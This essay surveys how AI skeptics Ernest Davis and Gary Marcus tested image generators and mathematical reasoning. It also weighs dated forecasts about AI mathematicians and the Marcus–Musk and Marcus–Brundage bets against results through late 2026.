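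Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they fit together. He said his own harder challenges had been only partly met. A few weeks earlier, in *Image generation*, he had asked Google's Imagen 4 for a horse riding an astronaut and got four failures out of four, while OpenAI's o3 did better on some of his old examples. In his reply to Alexander, *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he wrote a new prompt with five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. GPT-4o failed it four times in a row. Marcus also raised the possibility of contamination and predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

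Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and that he had already admitted that harder ones failed. His example of a harder prompt was a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. Alexander compared this failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, though he conceded that the model has the prompt in front of it the whole time.

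Both men expected long, strange prompts to fail, but they disagreed about why. Davis's July results fit Alexander's explanation slightly better, since most requests for a single odd part succeeded. But Marcus also found short prompts that failed. Imagen 4 could not draw a watch showing 3:20, and Marcus blamed the many advertisements in which watches show 10:10.

### What image generators still got wrong in 2026

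By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 could draw a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026) posted a picture from it in which the astronaut also rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Unusual numbers of body parts had also become easier to generate. *Don't Ride This Bike!* had said that ChatGPT could not reliably produce these, but *HoloCount* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can count what is in a picture, uses Gemini to make its images of animals with too many or too few parts. People still check each image and discard those with an unclear count, so *HoloCount* shows that Gemini can make such images but not how often it succeeds.

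Getting an image generator to change a particular part is harder. The blogger Keleher reports in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want* that he asked for a spider missing its left front leg and got one missing a different leg. His attempts to correct it produced a spider with five legs and a piece of the unwanted leg floating beside it. Another user later got the right spider after a few attempts.

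Larger tests confirm that image generators still tend to draw what is typical. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts about the ordinary world with prompts that changed one of its laws. All 14 systems did worse on the changed worlds. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93 out of 1 on the ordinary world. On the changed worlds, it scored 0.76 when the prompt described the result and 0.67 when the system had to work it out. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which gives zero for a changed world if the system did badly on the ordinary version.

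A simpler experiment by Lei and colleagues is closer to Davis's tests. Ten models with publicly downloadable weights drew common and rare pairs of things. They scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on the rare ones, which is worse but still far from the near-total failure of 2022. Models can still struggle with objects that have one very familiar appearance. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) reports that Nano Banana Pro, when prompted for a pentagonal Moon, drew some other five-sided figure.

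The word "no" has become much less of a problem for the best systems. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight systems would draw things that a prompt mentions but does not ask to see. On simple prompts with words such as "no" and "without," the three commercial systems made this mistake in at most 12% of images, against 34% to 64% for the open ones. But when the thing was hidden from view or existed only in somebody's thoughts, all eight drew it in about half or more of the images. For a prompt about a man reading a letter behind a desk, Gemini drew the page facing away from him, with the text readable to the viewer. These rates overstate the everyday problem, because Huang and colleagues kept a hand-written prompt only if Gemini had failed it at least once in three tries.

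Labelled diagrams come closest to a weakness that has lasted since Marcus's 2022 prompts. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”* (April 2026), Marcus granted that a bicycle diagram from Images 2.0 looked better than his older examples, but the label for the seat stay (part of the frame) was on a brake, the rear brake label was on a gear, and a spoke label pointed at nothing. In August 2026, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* still found that labelling "goes badly wrong." These mistakes matter more than a missing ear because people use diagrams to learn which part is which and may not notice the error.

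None of these tests included OpenAI's newer GPT Image 2.5. The company's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* was online by September 2026. As of May 2026, Davis's own list of experiments had no image test later than July 2025.

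## Mathematics tests and dated predictions

Grading is harder to dispute in mathematics than in stories and pictures, because most mathematics problems have one right answer. Davis mostly uses problems in which the mathematics is easy and the hard part is picturing the situation. He gave an example in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence*, his 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Someone pours 200 cubic centimetres of water into a cylinder 8 cm across, then sets a solid rock cube, 4 cm on a side, flat on the bottom. How high is the water?

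The water and rock together take up 264 cubic centimetres, and the cylinder's cross-section is about 50.3 square centimetres, so the water reaches about 5.25 cm and covers the cube. A solver has to know that rock keeps its shape, that water keeps its volume, and that the two can't occupy the same space to set up this calculation.

Davis wrote that no AI in 2023 could solve such problems reliably. Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, gave him a count of 16 for the words in a 17-word sentence and 11 for a set of 12 marbles. He also described an experiment in which an AI trained on school problems had apparently learned to multiply when a problem contained the word "every" and to divide when it contained "each."

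Davis thought the technology might still affect mathematical research even though it could not reliably count to six. He called the opposite view "not a safe assumption." Chess programs play very well without being able to name a fork or a pin, and he doubted that gaps in common sense would matter much for constructing formal proofs in pure mathematics. He expected them to matter in applied work and, with much less confidence, in reading proofs written by people.

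### The tests of 2023 and 2024

That summer Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 with two plug-ins, add-ons that let it call other software. Wolfram Alpha combines a calculation engine with a large store of scientific data, and Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) used 105 original problems. Davis wrote 32 numerical problems with fairly arbitrary details and 53 that needed no calculation, such as what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse. Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI, wrote 20 that people might find interesting in their own right.

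In September 2024 Davis gave the same problems to OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He reported the results in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024).

| System | Numerical (of 32) | No calculation (of 53) | Aaronson's problems (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | 8.25 | 30.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | 10 | 34.2 | 13.8 |
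| o1-preview, 2024 | 24 | 48 | 18 |

Random guessing would score 22.6 on the middle set, so GPT-4's scores there were worse than they look. Even with Code Interpreter, its score was only about two-fifths of the way from the guessing score to a perfect one. Davis and Aaronson thought anyone with an elementary-school understanding of eclipses could answer the eight eclipse questions, but GPT-4 got two right with one plug-in and three with the other. They guessed that GPT-4 was about as good overall as a middling undergraduate, though it failed some easy problems and solved some that strong students would find hard.

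Many of the mistakes were what Davis and Aaronson called "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 had suitable software but could not use it properly. It called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War and then stopped, although it can give the date without a plug-in. When Wolfram Alpha returned a correct distance in metres, GPT-4 made eight calls but failed to convert it to astronomical units. These failures are weak evidence about GPT-4's world model, since a person who understands a problem can still struggle with unfamiliar software.

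Davis and Aaronson called the scores meaningless in themselves because the choice of problems was arbitrary. Comparing the 2023 and 2024 scores is more informative, since the problems were the same. The numerical score more than doubled. Davis acknowledged that contamination may explain part of the gain, because the problems and their answers had been online for a year. Spatial reasoning remained the weak point.

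### Twenty problems in June 2025

For his next test, Davis wrote 17 new problems and kept three old ones. He aimed for problems that a talented but not stellar mathematics student could solve and that did not resemble the usual exercises. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (2025), he reports that o4-mini-high scored 83% with web search, or 86% with partial credit. Without web search, it scored 65%. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored between 68% and 78%, depending on how generously one grades two of its answers.

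The model solved four problems with web search that it had missed without it. Davis could not explain why searching helped, since none of the four had an answer that one would expect to look up. With so few problems, luck could account for much of the difference. He guessed that a good second- or third-year student with mathematical software would score 80 to 90%, but he tested no students.

All three versions missed a problem about a satellite that circles the earth over both poles every 14 hours 40 minutes. At 1:00 PM, it is heading south, directly above 40° north, 10° west. The task is to find when it will next cross the plane that contains the circle of latitude 40° north, and at what longitude.

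That plane is parallel to the equator, cuts through the earth at 40° north and extends into space. The earth's radius is about 6,378 km, so the plane lies 6,378 × sin 40°, or about 4,100 km, above the plane of the equator. The satellite orbits 24,042 km above the ground, or 30,420 km from the earth's centre. When it is directly above 40° north, it is therefore 30,420 × sin 40°, or about 19,550 km, above the equator's plane, which is still about 15,450 km above the plane through 40° north.

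The satellite reaches the lower plane when its angle from the equator, measured at the earth's centre, has a sine of 4,100/30,420, which makes the angle about 7.7°. It takes 79 minutes to travel the roughly 32.3° from 40° to 7.7°, so it crosses at 2:19 PM. In that time the earth turns almost 19.8° eastward beneath it, which puts the satellite at a longitude of about 29.8° west.

None of the three versions distinguished being above the latitude from being in its plane. Given Davis's first wording, they treated both phrases as meaning "directly above 40° north," which would put the next crossing on the other side of the earth at about 11:36 PM. When he added the earth's radius and the satellite's height, they treated both as meaning "in the plane," which would put the crossing at about 8:58 PM. GPT-4 had failed this problem in 2023, and o1-preview had confused the same two things in 2024. Davis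 had published the solution with the 2023 results, so contamination of the training data had evidently not helped.

A careful student could easily make the same mistake. Davis was more struck by a problem about two regions of the plane, one well to the left and one well to the right. One line cuts each region's area in half. A second line has a third of the left region's area below it and three-quarters of the right region's. The second line must therefore be lower than the first somewhere in the left region and higher somewhere in the right one, so the lines must cross between the outer edges of the two regions. A quick sketch makes this obvious, but all three versions gave the answer that the lines could cross anywhere.

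But these were exceptions. Davis had needed three hours to prove one of his own results, and all three versions found a simpler proof using a theorem he did not know. He concluded that the best version had largely mastered mathematics at this level, even on problems written by "a notorious AI-skeptic who did his level best" to confuse it. He wrote that collecting many such problems that it got wrong would now be laborious.

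That is a substantial concession from Davis, who had co-written an essay in April called *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, and he based it on his own test. The test does not settle whether language models alone can do the work, because these versions of ChatGPT could also run Python.

### "Pure fantasy"

Two weeks later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their AI systems had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Each system had earned full marks on five of the six problems and zero on the last. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Davis and Marcus called the results "awfully impressive." Davis had placed sixth in the USA Math Olympiad as a high-school student, so he could judge the difficulty. They pointed out that 26 contestants had done better, and they ridiculed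 an OpenAI researcher's comparison with the moon landing.

Neither company had explained why its system worked so much better than earlier ones, so Davis and Marcus saw little reason to believe that the new methods would carry over to other kinds of problems. They suspected from the odd, muttering style of OpenAI's proofs that its system was not a standard LLM. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had forecast AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, which Davis and Marcus called "pure fantasy." They wrote that an AI system had only ever proved one theorem of middling importance on its own, the Robbins conjecture in 1996.

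Schmidt had made the forecast in an episode of the podcast Moonshots (2025) published on 17 July. He called it likely that "worldclass mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based." He argued that mathematics uses a more limited language than ordinary speech and that AI can practise it without sensors or real-world data, so AI needs only more electricity to keep improving at it. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Computers don't have to listen to us anymore* (2025) quotes a weaker forecast he had made in April, that AI would be at the "tippy top of graduate math programs" within a year.

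Schmidt recorded the Moonshots interview on 5 June 2025, so his year ended on 5 June 2026, or on 17 July if counted from publication. For most of that time, AI produced useful mathematics but nothing that would make a person famous. In February 2026, Scientific American reported that AI had helped to mark about 100 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős as solved since October, mostly by finding existing results, though in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input. AI models together solved about eight out of ten research problems in a set called First Proof, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, but also wrote "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage." As late as April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*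 (2026) described some AI results as comparable to published papers and none as a "world-beating breakthrough."

On 20 May, 16 days before the earlier deadline, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, although human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The next famous problem to be resolved was the Jacobian conjecture, which Fortune (2026) reported on 21 July, four days after the later deadline.

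One such proof would make a human mathematician's reputation, and by that standard Schmidt's prediction came true about two weeks before his deadline. But world-class mathematicians usually have more than one important result, and they also choose problems and develop theories. That summer, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or "posing interesting new conjectures," The Algorithmic Bridge reported. Schmidt's prediction did not come true in time if it is judged by this broader standard.

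If the job is proving theorems, though, his prediction was off by months at most. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven.

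A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about the distribution of prime numbers, was made with AI and appeared in November. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that Claude had found a counterexample, so the answer is no. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong contributor djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

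A forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, so "pure fantasy" should be judged by what was known in July 2025. Davis and Marcus had good grounds for doubt then. Olympiad problems have known solutions and research problems may not, the companies had disclosed almost nothing, and one year was a very short time. Giving Schmidt's prediction a 10% chance would have been reasonable.

But "pure fantasy" suggests a chance close to zero, and the evidence did not support that. The single theorem from 1996 showed what older systems had done, while Schmidt's claim was about how fast new ones were improving. Davis had just measured some of that improvement himself. His *Bulletin* article had also argued that AI might not need common sense to do pure mathematics, which was a reason to take the forecast seriously. The Olympiad essay did not mention this argument or address Schmidt's. Later results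 have also weakened the essay's doubts about generalization, at least within mathematics, although outsiders cannot tell how much of the later models' success comes from the methods behind the Olympiad results.

In February 2026, the Olympiad essay was still the latest entry in Davis's *Writings for a general audience*. OpenAI disproved the Erdős conjecture three months later.

### The offer to Musk and the bet with Brundage

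Davis also helped to write forecasts with clearer terms. In May 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 against it. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
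- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed three items on the list. Marcus had adapted the list from a text that he and Davis had just written for someone working with the forecasting website Metaculus, but he signed the offer alone. Others soon raised the pool to $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa 2022), but Musk did not reply. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system would have to do all three. This fits the word "general," but it also made the bet harder for Musk to win.

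Marcus used four of the five tasks, all except the cooking, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on in December 2024. The added tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise Brundage will give $20,000.

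Davis had originally framed the task in terms of proofs. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean or Isabelle so that a program can check every step. If the translation is wrong, a proof can pass the check without proving the original claim. In his *Bulletin* article, Davis described an experiment in which language models translated competition problems into Isabelle perfectly 25% of the time. One translation that the researchers had marked correct turned a question about how far two people walk upwards into a false statement about the sum of two distances.

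After Litt raised concerns about the task, he and Davis discussed how to narrow it. The proofs may now rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. To succeed, the AI must formalize all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics.

This sets a strict pass mark, which Davis and Marcus's earlier demands for reliability lacked. A system that succeeded on 95% of papers would have only a 36% chance of getting through 20 without a failure. An even chance would require a success rate of almost 97%.

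Forecasters nevertheless expect AI to manage the proof task before 2030. On the Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs*, the forecast probability of success by then was 85% in December 2024. It had risen to 90% by January 2025 and to 95.8%, with 140 forecasters, by August 2026. The question's deadline is two years later than the bet's.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters also saw a 96% chance that AI would accomplish more than two of the achievements he had originally proposed to Musk before 2030, so they thought he would have lost on those terms. The forecasts differ partly because the Brundage bet includes prize-winning books and discoveries, which are far beyond what most people can do.

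AI systems have since come much closer on formalization. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes how a start-up used AI to translate a modern proof into checkable code. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with such code. Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem also has a formal version that passed proof checkers. This progress counts against Davis's tentative conjecture that AI would have trouble reading human proofs, but less than it may seem, because the October papers and the counterexample were AI's own work, whereas the bet requires 20 papers from the existing literature.

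The film and novel tasks are harder to score because neither has an equivalent of 20 out of 20, so the judges will have to decide how many mistakes to allow. The bet requires an AI to follow a new film's plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarize the story without giving away spoilers or making things up. For novels, it requires reliable answers about plot and motives that go beyond the literal text. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task by the end of 2025 but could not do any four of the ten tasks. Metaculus forecasters had already put the chance of success with novels before 2030 at 99%.
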